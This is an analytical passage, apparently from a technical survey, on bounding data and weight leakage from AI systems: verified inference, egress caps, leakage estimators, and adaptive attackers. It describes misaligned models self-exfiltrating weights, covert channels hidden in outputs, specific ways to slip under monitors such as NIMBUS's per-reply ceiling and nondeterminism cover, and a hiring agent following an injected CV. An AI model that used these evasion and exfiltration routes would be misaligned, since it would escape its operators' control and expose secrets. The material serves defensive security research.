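Later tests support the lower figure, but even this is too high for an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, ran such an alarm on streams of 250 honest answers. It went off in 98 to 100 percent of the streams, depending on the model, and in 98.4 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. If false alarms occur at random, 98.4 percent implies about four false alarms in each stream of 52,000 tokens, or 0.008 percent of tokens.

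The same alarm never went off against an attacker who didn't know the seed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this attacker could send an estimated 0.12 bits per token, more than the 0.08 bits in the headline result, because the altered tokens counted as suspicious rather than dangerous. The 0.5 percent limit depends on suspicious tokens staying as rare as they are in honest traffic. If the operator allowed any number of them, an attacker could send up to 3 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how many to allow.

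Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a test that adds up evidence over many answers. Its score starts at 1 and rises when an answer contains a kind of mismatch that noise rarely causes. Otherwise the score falls or stays the same. The alarm goes off at 200. They set the size of each step so that honest traffic can't raise the score on average, so the chance that honest traffic ever sets off the alarm is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Adding an equal allowance for errors in measuring honest traffic brings the limit on the chance of any false alarm to 1 percent, as long as the prompts and hardware stay the same as during calibration. In the experiments, no honest stream set off the alarm.

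The table shows how often the new test caught attacks within 250 answers:

| Attacker | Model | Leak, bits per token | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the seed | All four models | 0.10 to 0.18 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
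| Knows the seed | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The test does badly on the last two models because their honest reruns differ in about 1.7 percent of tokens, compared with about 0.5 percent for the other two. An attacker can disguise changes as this normal variation. At 0.03 bits per token and 250 billion tokens a day, copying out a terabyte of uncompressed weights would take nearly three years. But the 250 answers in one undetected stream could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for sixteen API keys.

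### What the check can't see

The limit covers only information carried by the choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no side channels, such as the timing of answers, and can't physically remove the hardware. They also assume that the verification server and the logs are secure, and that the attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will sample. The limit doesn't hold if the attacker also controls the verifier. The guarantee becomes much weaker if the attacker can influence the seed, because the choice of seed can then carry information even in answers that match perfectly when rerun. An operator who relies on the guarantee shouldn't let customers set their own seeds.

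A company may not be able to protect all these parts from a powerful state on its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026) contains draft requirements for the highest of five security levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. Some of the requirements approximate what governments can do, and the draft identifies where government involvement may be necessary.

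The check also doesn't restrict a misaligned model, because it only establishes that an answer came from the right model with the right prompt and seed. If the email assistant's model puts the reset code into a reply, the trusted copy, which has the same weights and the same inbox in its context, produces the same reply. Every token matches, so the verifier flags nothing. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme doesn't defend against a model that reveals its own weights when running exactly as designed.

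A model can't normally read its own weights while answering a question unless it has access to the files, for example as an agent working inside the company's systems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out, among its risk pathways. If such an agent tampered with the server's sampling code, it would be in the same position as the attacker in the game, and the verifier could catch it. If it sent the data through its ordinary answers or tool calls, only restrictions on its access and on the content and amount of its output would limit the leak.

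### Caps on outgoing bandwidth

A cap on data leaving the data center limits both a misaligned model and a compromised server. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict data flowing out of the secure environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, stealing them tends to cause unusual traffic that security systems can block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. The announcement doesn't include a figure for the cap.

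For any stated cap, the time is the size of the weights divided by the amount the attacker can send per day. For a terabyte of weights:

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Attacker can send per day | Days needed | Days needed after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB per day | 1,000 GB | 1 | 0.06 |
| 100 GB per day | 100 GB | 10 | 0.6 |
| 10 GB per day | 10 GB | 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 GB per day, with verification | 5 GB | 200 | 12.5 |
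| 100 GB per day, with verification | 0.5 GB | 2,000 | 125 |

The two rows with verification apply only to a compromised server that sends everything through checked answers. Only the cap limits a misaligned model, so its times are those for the same cap without verification.

A cap can't be lower than what customers need. In February 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* estimated that a leading model's total lifetime output might be similar in size to its weights, and is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude larger. In the example from Rinberg and colleagues, the service sends that much text every day, so a cap that allows all of it provides almost no protection.

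Redwood Research suggested compressing the answers. The AI company places a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, both inside and outside the protected data center. The inside copy predicts the strong model's answer, and the data center sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. The outside copy then reconstructs the full text. Tokens that the weak model predicts with high probability require almost no data, and less predictable ones require more. ADLER's ledger also measures departures from a public reference, but this scheme measures them in actual traffic.

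Redwood Research thought a hundredfold compression, to about 0.1 bits per token, was plausible but was very uncertain. At that rate, a day's output of 250 billion tokens would fit into about 3 gigabytes, and sending a terabyte of weights would take 320 days. Unlike verification, this limit doesn't depend on who chose the tokens. If a misaligned model wrote random-looking data into its answers, that data would use up the allowance much faster than ordinary text.

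In 2024, Redwood Research estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply stop attackers from extracting weights without breaking into the building, and about a 60 percent chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defense. An attacker who can't copy the weights might still run the model on the compromised servers for their own purposes.

No workable cap protects a small secret. At 1 gigabyte a day, which is less than any limit in the table, an attacker can send out a 128-bit API key in about a thousandth of a second.

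## How are leaked bits estimated when nothing has been proved?

Evaluators plant secrets in an agent's data, run the agent many times, and measure how much of each secret they can recover from its behavior. At best, this gives a lower bound on how much leaked to the receiver they tested. To limit leakage, evaluators need an upper bound, which testing can't supply for an agent that could behave in any way.

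### Why tests give lower bounds

Suppose the email assistant can send a reply in any of sixteen distinguishable minutes, and an evaluator wants to know how much a misaligned version could signal this way. The evaluator writes a sender, which hides random bits in the sending time, and a receiver, which tries to read them back. Let X be the hidden bits, O everything an outsider could observe, and Y the receiver's reading. The data-processing inequality then gives

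$$I(X;Y) \;\le\; I(X;O) \;\le\; C,$$

where C is the Shannon capacity. The first step follows from splitting the information that O and Y together carry about X in two ways:

$$I(X;O) + I(X;Y\mid O) \;=\; I(X;Y) + I(X;O\mid Y).$$

The receiver works only from O, so Y adds no information once O is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. The second step holds because capacity is the largest value any way of sending can reach.

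A reply timed to arrive in one of sixteen minutes can carry 4 bits, but a receiver who notes only whether it came in the first or last eight minutes recovers at most 1. A better sender or receiver would raise the number of bits recovered, so that number is a lower bound on Shannon capacity. It is also a lower bound on min-entropy capacity, which is never smaller than Shannon capacity.

Running more tests does not turn this into an upper bound. In *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*, Boreale (2014) compares a program that always prints 0 with one that prints 1 if its input is 42 and otherwise prints 0. The first has a capacity of 0 bits and the second 1 bit, but an evaluator who tries random inputs needs about as many runs as there are possible inputs to tell them apart. Similarly, finding the leak in the assistant that stays silent only when the reset code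 is 000000 would take about a million conversations, and finding a similar leak about the API key would take about 2¹²⁸.

Lower bounds from sampling can still be close to the true capacity if the evaluator controls the inputs. In Boreale's experiments on small deterministic programs with inputs of 24 to 32 bits, the best sampling method established 95 to 99 percent of the true capacity in bits with half a million runs.

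### Counting, and correcting the count

The simplest estimate comes from putting the observed frequencies into the formula for Shannon leakage. Suppose an evaluator runs the assistant 20 times, ten with an even reset code and ten with an odd one. If the assistant replies in six of the even runs and four of the odd runs, the formula gives 0.029 bits.

But an assistant that decided by tossing a coin would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. Chance differences between the rows look like leakage, and nothing offsets them, because the formula never gives a negative result. The estimate is therefore too high on average. The Miller-Madow correction subtracts the approximate size of this error:

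$$\hat I_{\text{corrected}} = \hat I_{\text{counts}} - \frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2}.$$

Here r is the number of values of the secret, c the number of different observations, and N the number of tests. In the example the correction is 0.036 bits, so the result is slightly negative, and evaluators usually report zero. If the assistant really replies to 60 percent of emails when the code is even and 40 percent when it is odd, the true leak is 0.029 bits, so the reported zero is too low.

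The correction can be far too large when there are many possible secrets and observations. *Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis* (Lee, Minocha and Böhme, 2025) explains that it overshoots if many combinations of secret and observation are missing from the sample. Suppose an assistant always reveals a three-digit code in full, and an evaluator runs 10,000 tests. The counts correctly give about 10 bits, but the correction subtracts 72 bits, so the evaluator would report zero for a complete leak.

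Lee and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities of the missing combinations, using a method that ecologists use for species missing from a survey. In their tests, the resulting figures tended to be too high, which is the safer error for a security evaluation, but they do not prove that the figure is always an upper bound.

### What a measured zero means

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) uses corrected counts to test a monitor that inspects and rewrites an agent's outgoing messages. Metere works for Enclawed, which builds the monitor. For each way of hiding data, Metere wrote a sender that hides random bits in a harmless message and a receiver that decodes whatever survives the monitor. The main text tests used 20 trials for each sender and setting. Metere pooled the pairs of hidden and recovered bits from all trials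 and calculated the corrected information per hidden bit.

With every protection switched on, the estimated leak was zero bits for every text sender. Under the default settings, which only log some kinds of suspicious message, four senders got everything through, although the monitor flagged every attempt. Across text, images and audio, fourteen of the fifteen senders ended at zero. The monitor could not stop the other one but limited it to 3 bits per image.

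Metere avoids the common shortcut of converting the receiver's accuracy directly into bits. A receiver that is only guessing will rarely score exactly 50 percent in a finite test, so the shortcut would almost always show a leak from a closed channel. At 48 percent accuracy, for example, it would give a leak of about 0.001 bits per hidden bit.

The zeros are good evidence that these senders no longer work with these receivers, but they don't limit what other pairs could leak. Under one setting of the image filter, a receiver fell to 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, while a sender adapted to the filter still got every bit through. The default setting stops both senders, but Metere accepts that one more adaptation would recover everything, so the monitor's true capacity under that setting is well above the measured zero.

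Comparing bits one at a time can also miss a leak. Suppose a defense randomly flips either every bit of a 128-bit API key or none of them. Each bit the receiver recovers is then right half the time, so a bit-by-bit comparison finds zero information. But the receiver has narrowed the key down to two candidates, which is a leak of 127 bits.

Twenty trials are also too few to find rare leaks. An agent that sends the whole key in one out of a hundred conversations has an 82 percent chance of never sending it in twenty. Metere notes that the zeros also leave out the one bit an agent can leak by choosing whether to send a message.

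### Learned estimators and their ceilings

Counting doesn't work for free text, because almost every reply is different. Learned estimators replace the table of counts with a critic, a neural network that scores how well a secret and a reply match.

One such estimator, InfoNCE, gives the critic a reply together with K possible secrets, only one of which was in the agent's context. The critic's scores determine a probability for each candidate. If the true secret gets probability q, the estimate for that reply is

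$$\log_2 K + \log_2 q.$$

The estimate is zero when the critic can't tell the K candidates apart and gives each a probability of 1/K, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when the critic is certain of the right one. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) states that the average estimate is a lower bound on the Shannon leakage and approaches the true value as K grows. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) points out that for any fixed K, the estimate can't exceed log₂ K even with a perfect critic.

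The ceiling limits what NIMBUS can detect. NIMBUS is a monitor from *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026), built to catch credentials leaking slowly over a conversation. It scores each reply with InfoNCE and blocks the reply that brings the running total up to a budget. Because it compares the true secret with sixteen others, no reply can score more than log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. The tested budget was 10 bits, and NIMBUS starts removing suspicious tokens at 9, so an agent could send a complete API key in each of two replies, for a total of at most 8.2 bits, without triggering either response. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge this and rely on two other monitors to catch large leaks, one of which looks for planted fake credentials in the output.

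In a test on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight leakage attempts, NIMBUS caught 90 percent of the conversations and blocked no harmless ones. Detectors that judged each reply separately caught at most 12 percent. In the conversations NIMBUS missed, the attacks came early and the conversation ended before the total estimated leakage reached the threshold. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation.

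A leakage budget needs an upper bound on each amount deducted from it, but InfoNCE gives a lower bound. As with MNC's risk score, the estimate may be close to zero for an encoding the critic has not seen before, even if that encoding leaks many bits. Chauhan and Revankar therefore call the estimate a learned score and say it is not a certified upper bound.

Another learned estimator, MINE, has no fixed ceiling. It relies on an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan that holds for any bounded critic f:

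$$I(S;O) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[f] \;-\; \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\!\left[e^{f}\right].$$

The result is in nats. A matched pair is a secret and a reply from the same run, and a mismatched pair takes them from different runs.

The second average can depend almost entirely on pairs too rare to show up in a test. Suppose the assistant always prints the reset code, and the critic gives 50 if the code in the reply equals the secret and 0 otherwise. One mismatched pair in a million agrees by accident. When those pairs are included, the formula gives the correct 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits. But a sample of a thousand mismatched pairs will almost certainly contain none of them. The second term is then zero, and the estimate is 50 nats, or 72 bits, for a secret that has only 19.9. The formula is guaranteed to give a lower bound when it uses the true averages, but sample averages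 can be far from them.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) compared several estimators on artificial data whose true mutual information was known. When that information was large and samples were few, InfoNCE gave stable estimates that were much too low. Another estimator, NWJ, was right on average but varied widely from sample to sample.

### How many tests a 128-bit key would take

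A better critic does not solve this. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit for every estimator that is meant to work without assumptions about the data. Let B be any rule that turns N test results into a figure which, whatever the distribution of secrets and outputs, is at most the true Shannon leakage with a probability of at least 99 percent. Then for N of 50 or more, with a probability of at least 96 percent,

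$$B \le 2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

An evaluator can therefore certify a leak of at most 27 bits with a thousand tests and at most 47 bits with a million. Certifying that all 128 bits of an API key had leaked would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ tests.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. Suppose N tests involve N different keys. If the keys came from a pool of about 150N² values, N draws would rarely include a repeat, so the evaluator can't rule out a pool this small. A key from such a pool has an entropy of only ln(150N²), or about 2 ln N + 5 nats, and can't leak more than that. A figure that is safe for every distribution must allow for this possibility.

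This contradicts a theorem in the paper that introduced MINE, according to which the number of samples needed grows only moderately with the leakage. McAllester and Stratos traced the discrepancy to a misapplied inequality in the theorem's proof.

An evaluator who plants the secrets knows their distribution and can therefore avoid the limit. Suppose the evaluator draws a fresh random 128-bit key for each of 100 tests, and the receiver recovers the whole key every time. With 99 percent confidence, the true success rate is at least 95.5 percent. A blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the min-entropy leakage is at least 127.9 bits. McAllester and Stratos allow for bounds of this kind, which depend on a specific distribution. The limit matters most when no receiver can reconstruct the key and the evaluator has only a critic's scores.

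A hundred failures are much less informative. From them, the evaluator can conclude with the same confidence only that this receiver succeeds less than 4.5 percent of the time. For a 128-bit key, that rate would still mean a min-entropy leakage of 123.5 bits. Lowering this upper bound to 10 bits by testing alone would take more than 10³⁵ tests, and the result would still apply only to this receiver.

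### Estimating the attacker's best guess

The estimates from counts and critics measure Shannon leakage, not the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, estimate that chance directly. Their target is the Bayes risk R*, the lowest error rate that any attacker could achieve when guessing the secret in one try from the output. Min-entropy leakage follows from it:

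$$L_\infty = \log_2 \frac{1-R^*}{V(S)}.$$

V(S) is again the chance of a correct guess without the output. The evaluator collects examples of secrets and outputs, trains a classifier to predict the secret, and measures its error on fresh examples. For some classifiers, the error provably approaches R* for any system as the number of examples grows.

The F-BLEAU tool combines counting with nearest-neighbor classifiers. Counting doesn't help with an output that never appeared among the examples, so a nearest-neighbor classifier predicts the secret that went with the most similar output among them. On an artificial system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, where similar outputs usually came from the same secret, counting needed 35,016 examples to get close to the true value, while the nearest-neighbor method needed 333.

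This advantage depends on the system. Cherubin and colleagues also built a system with two secrets in which neighboring outputs always belong to opposite secrets. Each output reveals the secret with certainty, but for some sample sizes one of the nearest-neighbor methods did worse than random guessing, so an evaluator relying on it would have reported no leakage.

Cherubin and colleagues connect such failures to the no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning. Averaged over all possible systems, every learning rule, including random guessing, does equally well on outputs missing from its training data. So no estimator can guarantee a given accuracy on every system after a fixed number of tests. The researchers recommend running several estimators and using whichever converges fastest.

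For an agent, the evaluator has to decide what makes two replies similar. Similarity of meaning may work well for accidental leaks, where replies about the same secret tend to resemble each other. It would probably fail against a misaligned agent that scrambles the secret with a key it shares with an accomplice, since similar replies could then carry unrelated bits. No classifier can have an error rate below the Bayes risk, except by luck in the test sample, so the estimate is a lower bound on leakage. A high error rate may reflect a poor classifier rather than a small leak.

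The secret must also have few enough possible values for a classifier to learn. An evaluator can't collect examples of every API key, but could plant one of two keys in the agent's context and train a classifier to identify which one from the output. If the classifier is right 90 percent of the time, the output leaks at least log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, about which key was planted.

### Measuring influence inside the model

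An evaluator with access to a model's internals can study how the model's output depends on each part of the prompt without training a receiver. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) introduced Geometric Information Flow (GIF), which gives an upper bound in bits on a quantity other than the leakage of a secret.

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. GIF estimates how much information flows from a span of the prompt, such as one sentence of an email, to the output. The estimate is based on how much the probabilities of the next token would change if small random noise were added to the span's embeddings. If they would hardly change, little information flows. GIF defines the flow as the mutual information between the noise U and the next token Y.

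This is too expensive to calculate exactly for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the model near the given prompt:

1. They use the model's derivatives to find how strongly the next-token probabilities react to a small change in the embeddings. For a change u, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is about ½uᵀMu, where M is a matrix calculated from those derivatives.
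2. They replace the model with a simpler channel that multiplies the noise by a fixed matrix and adds standard Gaussian noise. They choose the matrix so that the channel reacts to small changes exactly as M prescribes.
3. They calculate the information that this channel carries, for which there is a formula:

$$\text{GIF} = \tfrac12 \sum_i \log_2\!\left(1 + \tau\lambda_i\right).$$

Each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of M and measures the reaction to changes in one direction. The evaluator chooses τ, the variance of the noise added to the embeddings.

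The main theorem is that the true flow is at most GIF plus an error that becomes negligible relative to τ as τ shrinks toward zero. Lean, a computer proof assistant, has checked the proof. But the guarantee covers only vanishingly small changes around one particular prompt, and replacing one reset code with another is a much larger change. For example, if the earlier assistant that stays silent only for 000000 has the code 482913 in its prompt, small changes to the code's embedding may have no effect on the output. GIF would then be about zero, although the assistant has a capacity of 1 bit.

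The figure also depends on τ. If the output reacts in only one direction and τλ is 3, GIF is 1 bit. Making τ five times as large gives 2 bits for the same model and prompt.

In the paper's main example, an agent screens job applicants. Its instructions require five years of experience, but one applicant's CV contains an injection telling the agent to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The agent does so. GIF assigns 82 bits of flow to the injection, 27 to the system prompt with the hiring criteria, and 16 to the neutral remainder. These figures indicate that the injection influenced the recommendation most. They don't mean that the attacker received 82 secret bits, because the attacker wrote the injection and learns nothing new by seeing its effect.

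Štorek and colleagues tested whether GIF could find the text responsible for a violation. They ranked the tokens in the prompt by their influence on an agent's action and measured the share of the top 50 that belonged to known injections or private data. The table shows how well this share separated runs with a violation from runs without one, averaged over six models. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

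| Benchmark | GIF | Simpler gradient method | Attention-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (leaks of private data) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

GIF did clearly better than the method based on the model's attention weights. It barely beat the simpler gradient method, which measures only the effect on the token the model produced and has no theorem about information behind it. GIF also did worst on the benchmark about leaks.

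GIF is useful as a filter. Using the three passages GIF selected as most influential for each action, the small model Qwen 3 8B judged violations on AgentDojo and MSB about as well as GPT-5.5 did using the full record, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

None of these tests checks the bit values. Štorek and colleagues compare rankings because different methods' scores are not on a common scale. They also estimate the scores from random probes to save computation. At the most accurate setting they tried, the estimates differed from the exact scores by 36 percent overall, although the two rankings were nearly identical. Replacing a model with one 200 times smaller, at 0.6 billion parameters, caused almost no loss in detecting violations, but the theorem then applies to the small model and not to the agent under test.

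### Which side each figure bounds

For comparison, the table starts with a proven limit, the count of possible outputs. "Lower" means the true leakage could be higher than the number shown.

| Method | What it bounds or estimates | From which side |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all possible outputs | Min-entropy capacity | Upper, proven |
| Counting distinct outputs seen in tests of a deterministic program | Min-entropy capacity | Lower |
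| Bits recovered by a fixed sender and receiver | Shannon capacity | Lower, apart from sampling error |
| The same with the Miller-Madow correction | Shannon capacity | Lower on average if the sample is large enough; a single figure can err either way |
| Estimating missing combinations | Shannon leakage in the tested setting | Neither guaranteed; tended to be too high in tests |
| InfoNCE, as in NIMBUS | Shannon leakage per reply | Lower on average, and never above log₂ K |
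| MINE | Shannon leakage | Lower in theory; estimates from samples can be too high |
| Recovering complete planted keys | Min-entropy leakage | Lower, at a stated confidence |
| F-BLEAU | Min-entropy leakage, through the Bayes risk | Lower, apart from sampling error; approaches the true value with enough tests |
| Geometric Information Flow | Influence of tiny changes in a span on the next token | Upper, but only in the limit of vanishing changes around one prompt |

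## What does an adaptive attacker do to the number?

An adaptive attacker can't push leakage above a proved capacity, provided the proof covers every input the attacker can choose. But leakage measured under one fixed attack can rise from almost nothing to the whole secret when the attacker switches to a different one.

An attacker can adapt to the assistant's responses by choosing each email based on earlier replies. They can also learn how the defense works and design the attack around it.

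### Why a capacity already allows for the best attack

What the assistant reveals depends on what the attacker sends. If x is the attacker's email, the channel gives a probability P(o|s,x) for each observation o, and the min-entropy capacity is the largest value over all possible emails:

$$C_\infty = \max_x \,\log_2 \sum_o \max_s P(o\mid s,x).$$

The 1-bit cap on an assistant that can only answer yes or no holds for every email, including those nobody has thought of yet. An evaluator who tests an unrestricted assistant with ordinary meeting requests measures the leak for only a few values of x. They may find that it leaks zero bits about the reset code, even though a different email would extract all 19.9.

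A theorem can have the same weakness if the numbers it uses were measured on too few inputs. For example, the two limits for inference servers rely on measurements from ordinary prompts.

Adapting to responses can greatly increase what a given number of queries leaks. Suppose the assistant will say whether the reset code is above any number the attacker names. Twenty numbers chosen in advance split the million possible codes into 21 ranges, so the answers leak at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. An attacker who uses each answer to halve the remaining range finds the code in twenty questions, a leak of 19.9 bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can't carry more than 20 bits, so counting possible outputs gives a cap that covers both attackers.

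*Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) proves that a long enough fixed list of queries can match any adaptive strategy. The list needs to be at most *n* times as long as the adaptive strategy, where *n* is the number of different queries available. In the example, a list of all 999,999 useful thresholds identifies every code. The theorem assumes that the system answers each query independently of the earlier ones, which isn't true of an agent with a memory. The factor *n* is also far too large to be of practical use for an agent that accepts free text.

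Boreale and Pampaloni showed that there is probably no efficient way to calculate the exact maximum leakage for systems with a compact description, even if the attacker's queries are fixed. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes earlier work that showed adaptive attackers greatly increasing the leakage of particular systems but left the worst case to future research. Counting outputs gives a cap without calculating the exact maximum, but the cap is sometimes too high.

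### A claimed minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a simple rule for converting leakage into attack effort. If each query leaks at most I bits of Shannon information about the attacker's target, their theorem states that any adaptive attacker who wants an error rate of at most ε needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries. At 0.05 bits per query and 1 percent error, that is 133 queries. A company could then set a limit on queries per customer with some confidence, if the theorem were right.

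The paper was a Spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, presents the formula as the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. *Spore* (2026) uses the formula to judge the efficiency of a new privacy attack.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the rule on seven models with three kinds of attack. The attacks were meant to extract a hidden system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), make the model produce content it should refuse (jailbreaks), or recover articles that the researchers had made the model forget (relearning). The fixed method kept rewording prepared instructions without using the model's responses, while two adaptive methods used those responses to revise the next prompt. Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries.

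The researchers then plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the estimated leakage. A slope of −1 means that halving the leakage doubles the number of queries. The table gives the slopes, averaged over the three kinds of attack:

| Model | Adaptive attacks | Fixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2, 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
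| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answer. Adding logits, the model's scores for possible tokens, cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Elsewhere, however, the paper reports only a roughly tenfold reduction from showing both. Making the model's output less random reduced the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries needed.

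These results help a company decide what to hide. They support the inverse relation between queries and leakage for the attacks tested. No adaptive attack in the tests beat the formula, but a better one might, so the results can't establish a minimum number of queries for every attacker.

### One query is enough

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the secret is whether the owner is negotiating to sell a company, with both answers equally likely, and the assistant truthfully tells anyone who asks. One reply leaks 1 bit and leaves the attacker with no error, but by the formula, an attacker would need log₂ 100, or about 6.6, queries to reach an error rate of 1 percent.

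The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality implies that the total leakage N·I must be at least the entropy of the target minus the uncertainty that an error rate of ε still allows. Kaneko and Baldwin state that this remaining uncertainty is below log₂(1/ε), and conclude that N·I is at least log₂(1/ε). What actually follows is

$$N \cdot I > H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon),$$

where T is the target. For the company sale, the right-hand side is 1 − 6.6, which is negative and therefore rules nothing out. The conference version Kaneko and Baldwin published contains the same step.

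*PACZero* (2026), a paper on private training of language models, proves that an attacker who guesses a yes/no fact correctly with probability s needs at least 1 − h(s) bits in total, where h(s) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability s. For every s, some system leaks exactly that much and lets the attacker succeed that often. Being right 99 percent of the time therefore takes 0.92 bits, about a seventh of the formula's figure.

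### A limit that holds

The correct limit comes from asking how uncertain an attacker can still be after making a guess that is wrong with probability ε. The attacker doesn't know whether the guess is right, which accounts for at most h(ε) bits. If it is wrong, the secret could be any of the other M − 1 values, which adds at most ε log₂(M − 1) bits on average. The queries must have supplied the rest of the secret's entropy. With M equally likely values,

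$$N \ge \frac{\log_2 M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(M-1)}{I}.$$

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a slightly looser standard version, which rounds h(ε) up to 1 bit. At 0.05 bits per query and 1 percent error, the limits are:

| Secret | Kaneko and Baldwin's formula | Limit from Fano's inequality |
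|---|---|---|
| A yes/no fact | 133 queries | 19 queries |
| Four-digit PIN | 133 queries | 262 queries |
| Six-digit reset code | 133 queries | 394 queries |
| 128-bit API key | 133 queries | 2,533 queries |

The formula does not account for the size of the secret. It can overstate the protection for a yes/no fact, and its limit for the API key is about 95 percent lower than it could be. Kaneko and Baldwin derive the standard Fano limit for secrets with many values, then replace it with this shorter formula, which is valid but weak when the secret is large enough.

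The figure for I must also hold no matter what the attacker has already learned. Suppose one email gets the assistant to reveal the reset code, and the assistant sends the API key to anyone who quotes that code. Before the attack starts, the leakage is 19.9 bits for the first email and only about 0.00015 bits for an email quoting any particular code, because that code is almost certainly wrong. Kaneko and Baldwin define I as the largest leakage before the attack starts, so under their proof two emails would leak at most 40 bits. But an attacker who asks for the code and then quotes it gets both secrets, which total 148 bits. Using the Shannon capacity for I avoids this error, because it is the maximum leakage over every distribution of the secret, including those that arise during an attack.

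*Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states a Fano limit for attackers who use a fixed number of adaptive queries to steal an agent's hidden instructions and files. The limit needs a certified upper bound on the leakage per query, which none of the learned estimators provides.

Even a valid Fano limit depends on how often the attacker needs to be right, so it shouldn't be read as a safe number of queries. The 2,533 queries are the minimum for an attacker who wants to be right 99 percent of the time. An attacker who accepts a 1 percent chance of getting the key may need only 24. For example, an agent that sends the whole key with probability 1/2,560 in each reply leaks 0.05 bits per query, and an attacker would have a 1 percent chance of getting the key after 26 queries. If 0.05 bits were instead the min-entropy capacity per query, even a 1 percent chance would take more than 2,400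 queries. A rate limit meant to protect a key should therefore be based on min-entropy capacity.

### When accuracy costs only a logarithm

The logarithm in the formula is justified for an attacker who can repeat a noisy observation of the same small secret. For example, the assistant that replies to 75 percent of emails if the reset code is even and 25 percent if it is odd leaks 0.19 bits per email. Each reply triples the odds that the code is even, and each unanswered email divides them by three.

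Suppose the attacker keeps sending emails until replies outnumber silences by five, or the reverse. This takes about ten emails on average and brings the odds that the attacker is right to 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, so the attacker is wrong 0.4 percent of the time. Waiting for a lead of ten takes about twenty emails and raises the odds to 59,049 to 1. Doubling the average number of emails squares the odds, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds.

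But here too, an attacker can need fewer emails than the formula gives. For 1 percent error the formula gives 36, while an attacker who sends 19 and goes by the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) gives the general rule that an attacker's error falls exponentially with the number of independent observations. The rate depends on the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily the attacker can tell two distributions apart, and mutual information alone doesn't determine it. The number of observations needed therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/error. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) shows that this logarithmic growth holds whether attackers fix everything in advance, stop as soon as they are confident, or also adapt their queries. The constant in front of the logarithm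 differs, so attackers who also adapt their queries may finish several times sooner.

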